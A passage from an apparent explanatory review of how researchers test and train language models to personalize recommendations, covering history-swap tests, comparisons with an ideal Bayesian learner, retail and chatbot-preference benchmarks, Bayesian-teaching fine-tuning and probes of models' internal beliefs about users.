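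Results for individual users are even less reliable. Romanova and colleagues had about five test questions per user. In their 3-billion-parameter model, a tenth of the users accounted for 51% of the total effect of swapping histories, but the effect was almost as unevenly spread when the researchers reassigned the results to users at random. The uneven spread is therefore weak evidence that only a small minority benefited from personalization.

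### Another person's history

A swap test changes only the record and keeps the user, the instructions and the held-out options the same. The replacement should have the same format and length, so that the model doesn't just respond to having more or less text. *APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) matched the length when it gave shopping assistants another customer's record.

If accuracy falls, it is tempting to conclude that the model had learned something about the individual. Romanova and colleagues show why this can be wrong. They tested the same trained model with several replacement records:

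| Record supplied | Accuracy | Loss compared with own record |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% | |
| Other users' articles, matched by category and content | 78.4% | 0.9 points |
| A similar user's | 75.8% | 3.6 points |
| None | 74.5% | 4.8 points |
| A random user's | 69.2% | 10.1 points |

The model did worse with a random user's record than with no record, as expected if it uses history. But much of the loss seems to come from a change of topic, since a sports fan's articles are little help in classifying a story about parliament. When the researchers supplied only the category labels of the earlier articles, the gap between the user's own record and a random user's was still 8.7 points, or 86% of the original gap.

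The researchers also compared people whose data the model had seen in training with people who were new to it. Using a person's own record instead of a similar user's improved results by 3.2 points for the first group but only 0.65 points for the second, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. Claims about new customers therefore need to be tested on people whose data the model hasn't seen.

Every record in the flight task is about flights, so shared tastes are a bigger problem than topic. When the researcher swaps records at random in the 80/20 population, 68% of users receive a record from someone with the same taste, and their recommendations shouldn't change. Swapping only between thrifty and hurried users gives a sharper contrast, with the learner's accuracy dropping to 0% and the fixed rule's staying at 80%. A small loss of accuracy with a similar user's record doesn't show that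 personalization has failed, because two people who want the same things should get the same recommendations.

*PRIME* replaced each user's profile with another user's, at four levels of similarity, and all its accuracy measures fell. The paper takes this as evidence that its system responds to individuals and doesn't just follow popular opinion. However, each swap also replaced the model weights trained for the original user, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the user's written record.

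Users' records should be swapped after training. Romanova and colleagues trained a model on data that always replaced each user's record with the same other person's. Its accuracy was 78.9%, almost as high as that of the model trained on the right records, but fell to 76.1% when they gave it the users' own records. The model may have used the borrowed record to recognize the user, so training on swapped records can hide the effect the test is meant to measure.

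### Feedback that contradicts the default

The most direct way to test for a suspected default is to run two conversations with the same flight options, one in which the user always picks the cheap flight and one in which the user always picks the fast one. An assistant that learns from the user should start with the same recommendation in both conversations and end with different ones, whereas an assistant that follows a fixed default will make the same recommendations in both throughout.

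A test needs enough contrary choices to overcome a reasonable default. If users take their preferred type 80% of the time, each contrary choice shifts the odds by a factor of four, and ten in a row shift them by 4¹⁰, or about a million. An assistant that still recommends the cheap flight after ten such choices is either not using the evidence or started with odds of more than about a million to one that the user prefers cheap flights.

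An assistant can pass this test by repeating the user's last choice, so a changed recommendation doesn't prove that it has understood the user. The held-out options should therefore include new trade-offs, such as a flight that saves only ten minutes but costs $500 more. A third conversation, in which the user takes many cheap flights and one fast one, can reveal an assistant that overreacts. The models in the hotel experiments of Reusens and colleagues seemed to overreact after three choices of the more expensive room.

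### Comparison with an ideal learner

An ideal learner given the same choices and tested on the same held-out options shows how large a gain was possible. A model that gains 3 points from a user's history has achieved a quarter of the possible improvement if the ideal learner gains 12, and all of it if the ideal learner also gains 3.

Researchers can compare beliefs as well as recommendations, which can expose a model that reaches the right recommendation by accident. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) measured how closely changes in models' beliefs, for instance about an opponent's strategy, correlated with the changes that Bayes' rule prescribes. The correlation weakened over the interactions, so a comparison after only a few rounds may overstate how well a model updates its beliefs.

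An ideal learner is ideal only if its assumptions are correct, and the Bayesian Assistant's assumption that users never make mistakes is false for real people. In another example, a simulation from *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences*, an assistant that always chose the same tool for a given user and type of task could be right at most 90% of the time. Assistants that also read the user's requests exceeded this limit, because the user named the tool they wanted in the remaining 10% of rounds.

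### When a learner appears not to learn

A flat learning curve may mean that there is little left to learn. If 95% of users are thrifty and users take their preferred type 80% of the time, learning can raise accuracy by only 3 points. A researcher who scores 1,000 recommendations without history and another 1,000 with it has a margin of error of about 3.7 points on the difference, and could easily miss the whole effect.

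Noisy choices also flatten the accuracy curve. Qiu and colleagues tested assistants with simulated users who sometimes chose a flight other than their favourite. Every assistant, including the Bayesian Assistant, became less accurate as these errors grew more frequent. Scoring recommendations against the user's true favourite removes the errors from the test but leaves them in the feedback, so the ideal learner should receive the same faulty choices as the model.

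Even an ideal learner can fail a test that has too few rounds. In the 80/20 population with inconsistent users, for example, the learner's history gain and personal gain are both still zero after one choice.

Direct predictions can also hide what a model has inferred about the user, as they did with the original Gemma 2 9B. Calculating both gains for both kinds of prediction helps locate the problem. If only the belief-based predictions improve, the model has learned something about the user that doesn't improve its recommendations.

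Zheng and colleagues planted artificial preferences in their data to check that their test could detect personalization, because a finding of no personalization could otherwise be due to an insensitive test. They assigned each user a favourite type of content at random, increased its influence by a set amount, and tried to identify the favourite from the weights the model had learned. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the result on one dataset rose from 0.64 for the weakest planted preference to 1.00 for the strongest.

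### The smallest sufficient set of tests

To support a claim of personalization, a researcher needs at least three accuracy scores on the same held-out options: with no history, with the user's own history, and with another person's history of similar length and content. The users should be new to the model. Accuracy with the user's own history should exceed each of the other two scores by more than chance would explain. It should also exceed the accuracy of the best fixed rule, because a model with a poor default could improve a great deal and still do worse than a rule that always recommends the cheapest flight.

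The researcher should report these scores separately for users with unusual tastes, because an average can hide poor results for the people the default serves worst. To claim that a model does not learn, the researcher also needs to show that an ideal learner, or another method known to work, improves when given the same choices.

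## What real purchase and rating records show

The flight experiments are easy to score because the experimenters know what every simulated user wants, whereas shops only have records of what people bought and how they rated it. A prediction that fits those records may reflect the customer's taste, but it may also reflect a good product or a customer who tends to give high ratings.

### Why average ratings are hard to beat

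In a common test, a model predicts how many stars a customer will give a product. Researchers score the predictions by mean absolute error, the average gap between the predicted and actual ratings. Tan and colleagues compared three published language-model methods with two simple programs on 1,000 samples from Amazon reviews of books, clothing, kitchen goods and electronics. One program always predicts the customer's average past rating, and the other always predicts the product's average rating. Neither takes into account whether the customer likes that kind of product, yet they matched or beat the language-model methods in all four categories.

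If half of a customer's ratings are four stars and half are five, a program that always predicts 4.5 is never off by more than half a star. Even a perfect model of the customer's taste could reduce the error by only that half star.

The product's average rating is a fixed rule, because it gives every customer the same prediction. The customer's average rating comes from their own record, so it can mislead a researcher who relies on history gain and personal gain. Without a record, the program would have no evidence of how generously the customer rates, and a stranger's record would often lead to a wrong estimate. Both gains could therefore be positive even if the program has learned nothing about what the customer likes.

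### Ranking customers by how much they liked a product

Tan and colleagues' benchmark, PerRecBench, removes both averages. As in the kettle example above, the model ranks people who bought the same product by their relative ratings. Each person had rated more than 20 earlier purchases, and any two people in a group had relative ratings more than 0.6 stars apart. The benchmark has 200 groups of two people, 200 of three and 200 of four.

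For each person, the model saw a written profile and the four past reviews most relevant to the product. To get the ranking, Tan and colleagues asked the model to predict each person's rating separately, compare people two at a time, or rank the whole group at once.

They scored the rankings with Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs of people that the model puts in the right order (C) and in the wrong order (D):

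τ = (C − D) ÷ (C + D)

A perfect ranking has a τ of 1, a reversed one has −1, and random guessing averages 0. If the correct order is Ann, Ben, Cara and the model ranks them Ann, Cara, Ben, it gets two pairs right and one wrong, so τ = (2 − 1) ÷ 3 = 0.33. Without ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ) ÷ 2.

Across the three methods and three group sizes, the 19 models averaged between 0.02 (Ministral 8B) and 0.18 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet). Even the best model thus put only about 59% of pairs in the right order, where guessing gets 50%. The average scores of all 19 models show where the small successes came from:

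| People in the group | Rated separately | Compared in pairs | Ranked together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Three | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Four | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Seeing two customers side by side helped the models, but only in groups of two. The drop for larger groups is odd, since adding members to a group doesn't in itself lower Kendall's tau, and comparing two people from a group of three is the same task as comparing two people from a group of two. Part of the drop in the middle column may come from the sorting procedure that turns the comparisons into a ranking. With 200 groups of two, each single model's score also has a margin of error of roughly 0.14, so differences of a few hundredths between models mean little.

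Rating error was only weakly correlated with ranking quality when Tan and colleagues varied the prompts, the number of past reviews and the number of worked examples. One method with moderate rating error consistently ranked customers worse than random guessing would. Asking GPT-4o mini to reason step by step lowered its average tau from 0.15 to 0.12, and leaving out the written profile lowered it to 0.11.

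Subtracting each person's usual rating may not fully remove reviewing habits, because nobody can give more than five stars. Suppose three people all give a good kettle five stars, and their usual ratings are 4.7, 4.0 and 3.3. Their relative ratings are 0.3, 1.0 and 1.7, so the strictest reviewer appears to like it most. A program that predicts five stars for everyone would rank all three correctly when it rates them separately. The models' low scores in that column suggest that they gained little from this effect, but such a program's score would be a useful comparison.

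PerRecBench also has no equivalent of the Bayesian Assistant, so it doesn't show the highest score possible from the reviews. A customer may give a kettle two stars because it arrived broken, which no earlier review would predict. The low scores show that these models, all from 2024, learned little about individual taste from the reviews they saw, but not how much they could have learned.

### Choosing among products a customer has viewed

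Purchase records avoid the problem that some reviewers rate generously and others strictly. In APeB, Yang and colleagues collected 5,648 shopping sessions from a video and livestream platform where people can also shop. In each session, a customer searched at least twice, looked at ten or more products or videos, and bought something within 30 minutes of the first search. The model has to pick the purchased product from those the customer viewed. Customers viewed about 14 products on average, including at least nine others from the same category as the purchased one, so a random guess is right about 7% of the time.

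The model receives either the earliest search in the session that fits the purchase or the last specific search before it. The early search, such as "campus ootd" (outfit of the day), leaves most of the customer's wishes open, while the later one might be "oversized long-sleeve". The customer's history covers up to 60 days before the session and averages 187 interactions, including 18 orders. The prompts include at most 60 of these interactions.

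For comparison, Yang and colleagues trained UniSAR, a conventional recommender, on the platform's records of past searches and purchases. The table shows how often each system's first choice was the product the customer bought.

| Search | History | UniSAR | Qwen3 235B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | None | 14.1% | 21.2% | 23.8% |
| Vague | Own | 25.9% | 22.7% | 25.6% |
| Specific | None | 18.3% | 30.4% | 33.4% |
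| Specific | Own | 29.2% | 35.8% | 37.4% |

On vague searches, UniSAR and GPT-5.2 are nearly equally accurate when they have the customer's history. GPT-5.2 is right 23.8% of the time without the history and gains 1.8 percentage points with it, while UniSAR starts much lower and gains 11.8 points. Someone who saw only the scores with history would conclude that the two systems personalize equally well.

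UniSAR's gain from histories may be somewhat inflated, because a system that has learned to rely on them can do unusually badly without them. UniSAR was also worse than GPT-5.2 at finding other plausible products. With history, its top five choices included the purchased product in 59.2% of sessions with vague searches, compared with 78.3% for GPT-5.2.

A clearer request helped GPT-5.2 much more than the history did. Without the history, replacing the vague search with the specific one raised accuracy by 9.6 points. Adding the history to the specific search raised accuracy by another 4.0 points, a larger gain than it gave with the vague search. Perhaps a model can identify the relevant past purchases only when the search specifies what the customer is looking for.

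The amount of history made almost no difference to accuracy. Averaged across models, the first choice was right 23.4% of the time for the tenth of customers with the fewest past interactions and 23.6% of the time for the tenth with the most. Increasing the number of records in the prompt from 60 to 240 slightly lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, the two models in that test. These results resemble the flat learning curves in the flight task, although the first comparison is between different people, not between earlier and later recommendations to the same person.

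Measured accuracy depends heavily on the alternatives the model chooses among. When Yang and colleagues replaced the viewed products with random ones from the whole dataset, GPT-5.2's accuracy on vague searches rose from 25.6% to 95.9%. A model can then succeed by ruling out products that don't match the search. Systems that hardly distinguish one customer from another can therefore score almost perfectly in studies that use random alternatives.

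Newer models did no better. Given the customer's history, GPT-5.5 picked the purchased product 25.4% of the time after vague searches and 37.2% after specific ones. Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.1% and 35.1%. Yang and colleagues also let models work in several steps and look up details of the products and the customer's past activity. This raised GPT-5.5's scores to 26.6% and 43.2%, and Gemini 3 Pro's to 24.8% and 37.1%. The models had the history in all of these tests, so the scores don't show how much it contributed. Both models are much more recent than those in the flight experiments, though neither is among the newest at the end of 2026.

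No system could predict every purchase, because people also buy what the platform shows them first or what happens to be in stock. In a sample of 100 sessions, human judges picked the purchased item 34% of the time after vague searches, compared with 25% for GPT-5.2. After specific searches, the figures were 40% and 38%. With so few sessions, even the nine-point gap could be due to chance. If the gap is real, the sessions with vague searches contain some evidence of what the shopper will buy that the human judges used and GPT-5.2 did not.

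### A stranger's purchase history

A swap test on 500 sessions shows that GPT-5.2 does use the history, despite the small gain in first choices. In each comparison, the model chose between the purchased product and one viewed alternative, so guessing would be right half the time. Yang and colleagues kept the search and the products the same but gave the model either no history, another customer's history of the same length, or the customer's own history.

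| Model | Own history | Stranger's history | Search only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 83.1% | 68.1% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 67.7% | 68.3% |

GPT-5.2 has a history gain of 12.3 points and a personal gain of 15.0 points. The extra text alone can't explain the improvement, because a stranger's history of equal length made the model slightly less accurate than no history. The other two models show the same pattern. This is good evidence that current language models can use a real customer's record.

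The test gives less clear evidence of what the models use from a customer's history. Yang and colleagues didn't match the strangers' histories by product category, so part of the gain from using a customer's own history may come from the difference in categories. That history may also include an earlier look at the product the customer later bought, so a model could predict the purchase without inferring anything about the customer's taste.

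The customer's history doesn't seem to help mainly by showing their usual price range. Yang and colleagues counted the sessions in which GPT-5.2 preferred the purchased product in more than 60% of the comparisons. Adding the history raised the share of such sessions from 79% to 93%, and the share was still 91% when the model had the history but couldn't see the products' prices. Price was a poor guide to these purchases. When the only facts about the products were price, promotions and delivery, GPT-5.2 was right in 58.2% of comparisons. An assistant that always assumed customers want the cheapest option would probably predict these purchases poorly.

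### Why the history helps comparisons more than first choices

The history improves GPT-5.2's comparisons by 12.3 points but its first choices by only 1.8. Yang and colleagues don't reconcile these results. Part of the difference could be arithmetic, because a first choice is right only if the purchase beats every alternative. With about 13 alternatives, winning 70.8% of comparisons puts the purchase in this place on average:

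1 + 13 × (1 − 0.708) = 4.8

When the purchased item wins 83.1% of its comparisons, its average rank rises to 3.2. If adding the user's history mostly raised purchased items from the bottom of the list, it would improve many comparisons without changing many first choices.

But this can't be assumed. If the history improved a model's chances equally in every session, the model should also rank the purchased product first more often. The two tests also seem to have given the models different information. GPT-5.2's score of 83.1% matches its result in another test where it saw full product details, including materials and ingredients, whereas the prompt for first choices shows only titles and prices. A record of fragrance-free purchases is more useful if the model can check which moisturizers contain fragrance. Comparing two products may also be easier than choosing among 14.

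A smaller swap test measured the accuracy of first choices. With shuffled histories, accuracy fell from 24.2% to 21.9% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 22.7% to 20.5% for Qwen3. The direction of these drops matches the comparisons, and their size is consistent with the small gain in first choices, but 500 sessions are too few to measure a two-point difference precisely. To settle the question, researchers would have to run both tests on the same sessions with the same product details.

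Yang and colleagues suggest that models may fail to recover all the relevant preferences, or may use them badly when products are similar. To test this, they had GPT-5.2 turn each history into a list of preferences without seeing the products on offer, then gave models the list instead of the history. First-choice accuracy rose from 22.9% to 24.8% for Qwen3 and from 23.2% to 24.4% for GPT-4.1 mini, but stayed at about 25% for GPT-5.2. The original Gemma 2 9B likewise gained almost nothing in the flight task when the conversation spelled out the user's preferences. With real purchases, though, GPT-5.2's list may have been incomplete.

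### Histories about something else

A shopper's past purchases at least concern shopping, but an assistant often has to answer a request about one subject using only a history about another. *VIBE-BENCH* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation with 12,239 conversations that language models wrote for 3,504 invented people. Although these records aren't real, the test is relevant here because it shows what can go wrong when a profile doesn't resemble the preference a model needs.

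In the first task, the user describes a distressing event, and the model has to choose one of eight ways of coping with it. The user's earlier conversations about work and hobbies reveal a personality trait, such as extraversion, and a table linking traits to coping strategies determines the right answer. In the second task, the model decides whether the user's job fits their leisure interests, according to a theory that sorts jobs and interests into six types.

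Jiang and colleagues tested six models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 235B, on 128 people. The average accuracy was:

| Information about the user | Coping strategy | Job and interests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5% | 50.0% |
| All earlier conversations | 18.4% | 60.8% |
| A summary written by the model | 24.2% | 62.2% |
| Passages similar in meaning to the request | 22.7% | 55.7% |

Adding the full history made the choice of coping strategy slightly worse. Searching the history for similar passages hardly helped, which is expected when the clue to how someone handles grief is in a conversation about an unrelated topic such as football. The differences in the first column amount to about four people out of 128 per model, so they are weak evidence that histories do harm. They suggest that a long record gives little benefit when the model has to work out the connection itself. Two models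 that Jiang and colleagues had fine-tuned on the benchmark chose the preferred strategy every time when the history stated it outright, but less than 19% of the time when it did not.

A high score on this benchmark wouldn't show that a model had learned what one person prefers. The correct answers come from links between personality and coping that hold for groups of people, which Jiang and colleagues simplified to make the answers unambiguous. A model that applied these links would replace an assumption about everyone with an assumption about extraverts, much as the models in the hotel experiments did with students and business travellers. Jiang and colleagues warn that such links are weak starting assumptions, can turn into stereotypes, and should never override what a user says. The links that GPT-5-mini inferred from the benchmark's examples differed markedly from the correct ones. A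 low score may therefore mean that a model makes different assumptions about extraverts, not that it misread the user.

### How much personalization is worth

Even a perfect method for learning preferences would be of little use if people mostly wanted the same thing. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) estimated how much people could gain from personalized chatbot answers. They used 128,317 votes from Arena, a website where people enter a request, see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. From these votes, they estimated how much people value accuracy, length, tables, emoji and other features, and how much those tastes differ between people.

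A chatbot that assumes every user has typical preferences will be right about some features of an answer far more often than others. Most people like longer answers, and only 9% prefer shorter ones. The average person slightly prefers an answer with a table, but 42% of people would rather not have one, and 46% dislike emoji.

Fradkin and colleagues then simulated 1,000 users with tastes drawn from these estimates. Ten models had each answered 4,916 requests, and a program called a router chose which answer each user would see. The baseline was a fixed rule that always showed the answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the ten for the average user. The win rate is the predicted chance that the user prefers the router's choice to the baseline's, so 50% means no improvement.

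A router that picked the best answer for someone with average tastes had a win rate of 54%. A router that also knew the user's own tastes reached 65%. On the scale that Fradkin and colleagues use for how much a user values an answer, the two routers gained 0.25 and 0.81 over the baseline. Knowing the user therefore accounts for

(0.81 − 0.25) ÷ 0.81 = 69%

of the improvement. Much of it depended on having several answers to choose from. When the second router chose among ten answers from Gemini alone, it gained 0.55, about two thirds as much as with ten different models.

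Real platforms don't know a user's tastes at the start. Fradkin and colleagues simulated a platform that learns them by Bayes' rule from choices between two answers, starting with a correct prior about the population. Its win rate rose from 53% at the start to 60% after 40 choices. It had closed 29% of the gap between the two routers after 10 choices and 58% after 40. The Bayesian Assistant learned faster in the flight task, where it had only four weights to estimate and users never made mistakes. The simulated platform had to estimate 17 tastes from partly random choices. A real chatbot that seems not to adapt after five or ten pieces of feedback may therefore be doing nearly as well as possible.

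Fradkin and colleagues also told Gemini what the user likes, using up to four plain instructions such as a request for tables or short answers. Judged by the intended user's tastes, the resulting answers beat Gemini's ordinary ones 68% of the time, but judged by average tastes, they won only 49% of the time. For a different user, the average gain was slightly below zero. Like a swap test, this shows that the instructions made the answers better for one person without making them better in general. Unlike Gemma in the flight task, Gemini only had to follow stated preferences about style and didn't have to weigh several preferences against one another. Links to websites accounted for 42% of the gain, and even broken links count toward that figure.

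These win rates are predictions from the estimated tastes, because nobody voted on the routers' choices. The predictions also assume that a user's tastes stay the same from one request to the next. Most Arena votes can't be traced to a particular person over time, so someone who wants a table today and plain text tomorrow looks the same in the data as two people with different tastes. If much of the variation comes from individuals wanting different things at different times, learning from past choices helps less than it does in the simulation.

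A study of Arena's most active voters gives only limited help with this question. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked 20 language models separately for each of 115 people who had voted at least 25 times, then measured how closely each ranking correlated with the overall one (1 means identical order, 0 means no relation). The average correlation was 0.43 with one standard rating method and 0.04 with another. But each person had entered only about 59 different requests, so a typical model appeared about six times per person. Rankings based on so few votes would differ from the overall one by chance alone. They would be better evidence of lasting personal taste if the ranking from a person's earlier votes predicted that person's later votes.

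## Training models to follow the individual user

Changing the prompt hardly improved the original Gemma 2 9B's recommendations, but about an hour of further training raised its accuracy with simulated users from 37% to as much as 76%. The gain depended on which answers the model learned from, and was largest with answers that were often wrong.

### Correct answers and educated guesses

Qiu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's parameters to make it more likely to write what the assistant wrote in example conversations. They generated 6,240 five-round conversations, ten for each of the 624 simulated users, and trained Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on them.

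They made two versions of these conversations. In *oracle teaching*, the assistant always recommends the flight that the user is about to choose. In *Bayesian teaching*, it recommends whatever the Bayesian Assistant would recommend after the choices so far. For the traveller from the opening exchange, the assistant in an oracle example would start by recommending the $730 flight at 10:00 PM, before it had any evidence of the traveller's preferences. In a Bayesian example, it might start by recommending the $370 flight, then switch to late departures in the second round after the traveller corrects it.

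The table shows accuracy on held-out options after one round of feedback and after five. The Bayesian Assistant goes from 58% to 81%.

| Model | Original | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

Both kinds of training improved accuracy, and Bayesian teaching improved it more for every model. A fixed rule scores only slightly above one third with these users, so the trained models must have used the users' choices. As feedback accumulated, the trained models' accuracy also varied less from user to user, whereas the original Gemma's varied just as much as before.

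### Why the guesses work better

The oracle's answers are correct, but a model often can't work them out from the conversation. After one choice, even the Bayesian Assistant recommends the right flight only 58% of the time. In roughly four out of ten second-round examples, oracle teaching therefore trains the model to recommend a flight that the evidence didn't favour. After its first guess, the Bayesian Assistant bases its recommendations on the choices in the conversation, so a model can learn the rule behind those recommendations.

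This probably explains much of the difference, though perhaps not all. The oracle's unpredictable answers should average out with enough examples, but Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they trained on more conversations.

The researchers tested two other explanations on Gemma. The first was that mistakes of any kind help, because they stop a model from fitting its training examples too closely. To test this, they replaced 40% of the recommendations in the oracle conversations with randomly chosen wrong flights, roughly matching the Bayesian Assistant's error rate over five rounds. Gemma then reached only 45%, compared with 61% after ordinary oracle teaching. This result fits the explanation above, because random errors made the answers even harder to predict from the conversation.

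The second was that the Bayesian Assistant is a good teacher because its uniform prior happens to match the simulated users, who are all equally common. Qiu and colleagues therefore trained Gemma on the recommendations of three Bayesian Assistants with different priors:

| Prior of the Bayesian Assistant | Gemma after one round | Gemma after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 57% | 76% |
| The original Gemma's stated prior | 51% | 71% |
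| The opposite of Gemma's stated prior | 50% | 66% |

A suitable prior added five to ten points. But even the least suitable prior produced a better model than oracle teaching did, so the prior's suitability can't account for most of the gain.

### Training on preferences instead of recommendations

The original Gemma was poor both at inferring preferences and at using them to make recommendations. In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma to state the preferences to which the Bayesian Assistant assigned the highest probability, but not to recommend flights. This training improved Gemma's ability to infer preferences much more than its ability to use them in recommendations.

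| Trained on | Direct prediction | Belief-based prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original Gemma) | 37% | 48% |
| Recommendations | 76% | 72% |
| Preferences | 55% | 79% |
| Both | 78% | 79% |

After training on preferences alone, Gemma described users almost well enough to support recommendations as accurate as the Bayesian Assistant's, which were right 81% of the time. But Gemma's own recommendations were right only 55% of the time. Training it on both preferences and recommendations closed most of this gap.

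Qwen has the opposite mismatch. Bayesian teaching raised the accuracy of its recommendations to 68%, but its ratings of the user's preferences still led to the right flight only 36% of the time. A company that asked this model what it had learned about a customer would get a misleading answer.

Training methods that need less compute also helped. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones, raised Gemma's direct accuracy to 70%. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one answer over another, raised it to 66%. In that training, the preferred answer was the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation and the other was a random flight.

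### Hotels and online shopping

A model trained on flights might learn only about flights, so Qiu and colleagues tested the trained models on two other tasks without further training. In the first, 624 simulated users choose among hotels that differ in distance from the centre, price, rating and amenities, using the same kind of reward function as in the flight task.

The second task uses descriptions of real products in 100 categories. Each simulated user has a few goals, such as gluten-free food or running shoes with laces, and a program scores products by how well their descriptions match those goals. For comparison, the researchers trained separate models directly on shopping conversations, because this task has no Bayesian Assistant.

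| Task and model | Original | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, Gemma | 37% | 53% | 66% | 81% |
| Hotels, Llama | 41% | 56% | 65% | 81% |
| Hotels, Qwen | 36% | 48% | 59% | 81% |
| Shopping, Gemma | 54% | 61% | 73% | 84% |
| Shopping, Llama | 59% | 63% | 70% | 82% |
| Shopping, Qwen | 43% | 66% | 69% | 81% |

All scores are for the fifth round. The last column gives the Bayesian Assistant's score for hotels and the directly trained model's score for shopping.

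The hotel results are good evidence that the models learned something more general than facts about flights. The users are again evenly balanced, so a better default could hardly have raised Gemma's score from 37% to 66%. Training on flights with four features also helped with flights that had two to eight features, including some the training conversations never mentioned, such as the number of bags.

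The shopping results are harder to interpret. Between the first round and the fifth, the original Gemma improved from 46% to 54%, and the version trained with Bayesian teaching improved from 59% to 73%. With training, later feedback added 14 points instead of 8. But the trained model already led by 13 points after one round, out of a final lead of 19. Some of that early lead may come from better use of the first choice, and some from a better default or a better grasp of the task. Scoring each model before it sees any of the user's choices would separate these explanations.

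Bayesian teaching also had a less consistent advantage in shopping. Its lead over oracle teaching was not statistically significant for Qwen. For Llama, oracle teaching did not significantly improve on the original model.

### What training changed for real people

With the 500 real people, models trained either way improved from round to round, while the original models did not. Bayesian teaching again beat oracle teaching in all three model families. But it beat the original model at predicting people's actual choices in only some families, because the original models' assumptions already suited most of the participants.

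Both trained versions of Gemma were less accurate than the original before receiving any feedback. The Bayesian Assistant that produced the training examples treated users as just as likely to prefer expensive flights as cheap ones, so a model that imitates it loses the useful assumption that real travellers tend to prefer cheap flights. Training on examples from an assistant with a realistic prior might have preserved the original model's initial accuracy. The experiments with different priors don't show whether it would have, because they measured accuracy only with simulated users whose preferences were evenly balanced.

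With real people, the models trained on the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations were unexpectedly more accurate than the Bayesian Assistant itself. Gemma was also more accurate with simulated users who chose a flight other than their favourite 10% to 60% of the time. Gemma learned only an approximate version of the Bayesian Assistant's strict updating, and the approximation seems to handle inconsistent choices better.

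### Looking for beliefs inside the model

A model could match the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations without representing the user's preferences, for instance by picking the new flight most like the ones the user took before. Tsvilodub and colleagues looked inside the trained models for evidence that they represent these preferences. Most of their results concern Gemma, whose recommendations agreed with the Bayesian Assistant's 84% of the time after Bayesian teaching and 69% after oracle teaching.

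A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers. The researchers first trained linear probes, which are simple formulas applied to those numbers, to recover the probabilities that the Bayesian Assistant gave to the five possible weights on each feature. If a probe succeeds on new conversations, the numbers contain that information in an accessible form.

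The error, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the recovered probabilities match the Bayesian Assistant's exactly. Giving all five weights the same probability would produce an error of 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the feature. The probes' error was about 0.25 for the model with Bayesian teaching and 0.40 for the one with oracle teaching. For the original Gemma, the probes did no better than equal probabilities. The information became readable between about the 15th and the 25th of Gemma's 42 layers.

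Information can be present in a model without affecting its answers, so Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested whether changing the model's beliefs changed its recommendations. To plant the belief that a user likes long flights, for example, they averaged the model's internal numbers over the 500 conversations in which the Bayesian Assistant gave that preference the highest probability. They then mixed this average in equal parts with the model's numbers during an unrelated conversation. If the model uses its beliefs, its recommendation should change exactly when the same new belief would change the Bayesian Assistant's.

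The recommendation should have changed in only about a third of the conversations, so a model that ignored the intervention would be right most of the time. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on conversations where the recommendation should change and the accuracy on those where it should stay the same. A model that never changes its recommendation gets a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

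The model with Bayesian teaching scored 0.77. Adding random numbers of the same overall size had almost no effect, so the planted belief itself must have changed the recommendations. When the intervention failed, the model usually kept its old recommendation instead of switching to a wrong one. The model with oracle teaching scored 0.52, or 0.54 in the paper's more detailed breakdown, close to the score for never changing the recommendation. The oracle result is weaker evidence because the researchers chose the layers and the strength of the intervention to suit the other model. Oracle teaching may have produced beliefs that affect recommendations in a different part of the network.

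### From the model's beliefs to its recommendations

Two further tests help explain why the two trained models differ. When the researchers gave the oracle-taught model beliefs from the Bayesian-taught model, its balanced accuracy rose from 0.52 to 0.61. When they did the reverse, the Bayesian-taught model's accuracy fell from 0.77 to 0.61. Better beliefs therefore account for part of the Bayesian-taught model's advantage, but the oracle-taught model also made less use of them.

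The researchers then used the Bayesian Assistant's formula to calculate recommendations from the beliefs that the probes had recovered. For the model trained with Bayesian teaching, these recommendations matched the Bayesian Assistant's 86% of the time, only two percentage points more often than the model's own recommendations did. For the model trained with oracle teaching, they matched 78% of the time, nine points more often than the model's own.

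Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that Bayesian teaching makes a model "as Bayesian as its beliefs allow" but not a genuine Bayesian decision maker. The model's recommendations are about as good as its beliefs permit, but those beliefs are still less accurate than the Bayesian Assistant's.

Gemma also seems to form those beliefs differently from the Bayesian Assistant, which updates its probabilities after each round and needs no record of earlier rounds. When the researchers restricted information flow inside Gemma so that it had to work this way, agreement fell from 84% to 56%. When they let it draw on all the earlier choices at once, agreement fell only to 68%, so Gemma probably combines the whole history when it makes a recommendation.

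The conclusion describes Gemma and Llama better than Qwen. The intervention worked less well on Llama than on Gemma, and hardly at all on Qwen. Recommendations calculated from Qwen's recovered beliefs were 7 points better than Qwen's own recommendations after Bayesian teaching and 6 points better after oracle teaching, so there is no sign that Bayesian teaching improved how Qwen uses its beliefs to make recommendations. All of the tests used the flight task, and the probes could detect only information that can be extracted with a simple formula.

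### Steering a model without training it

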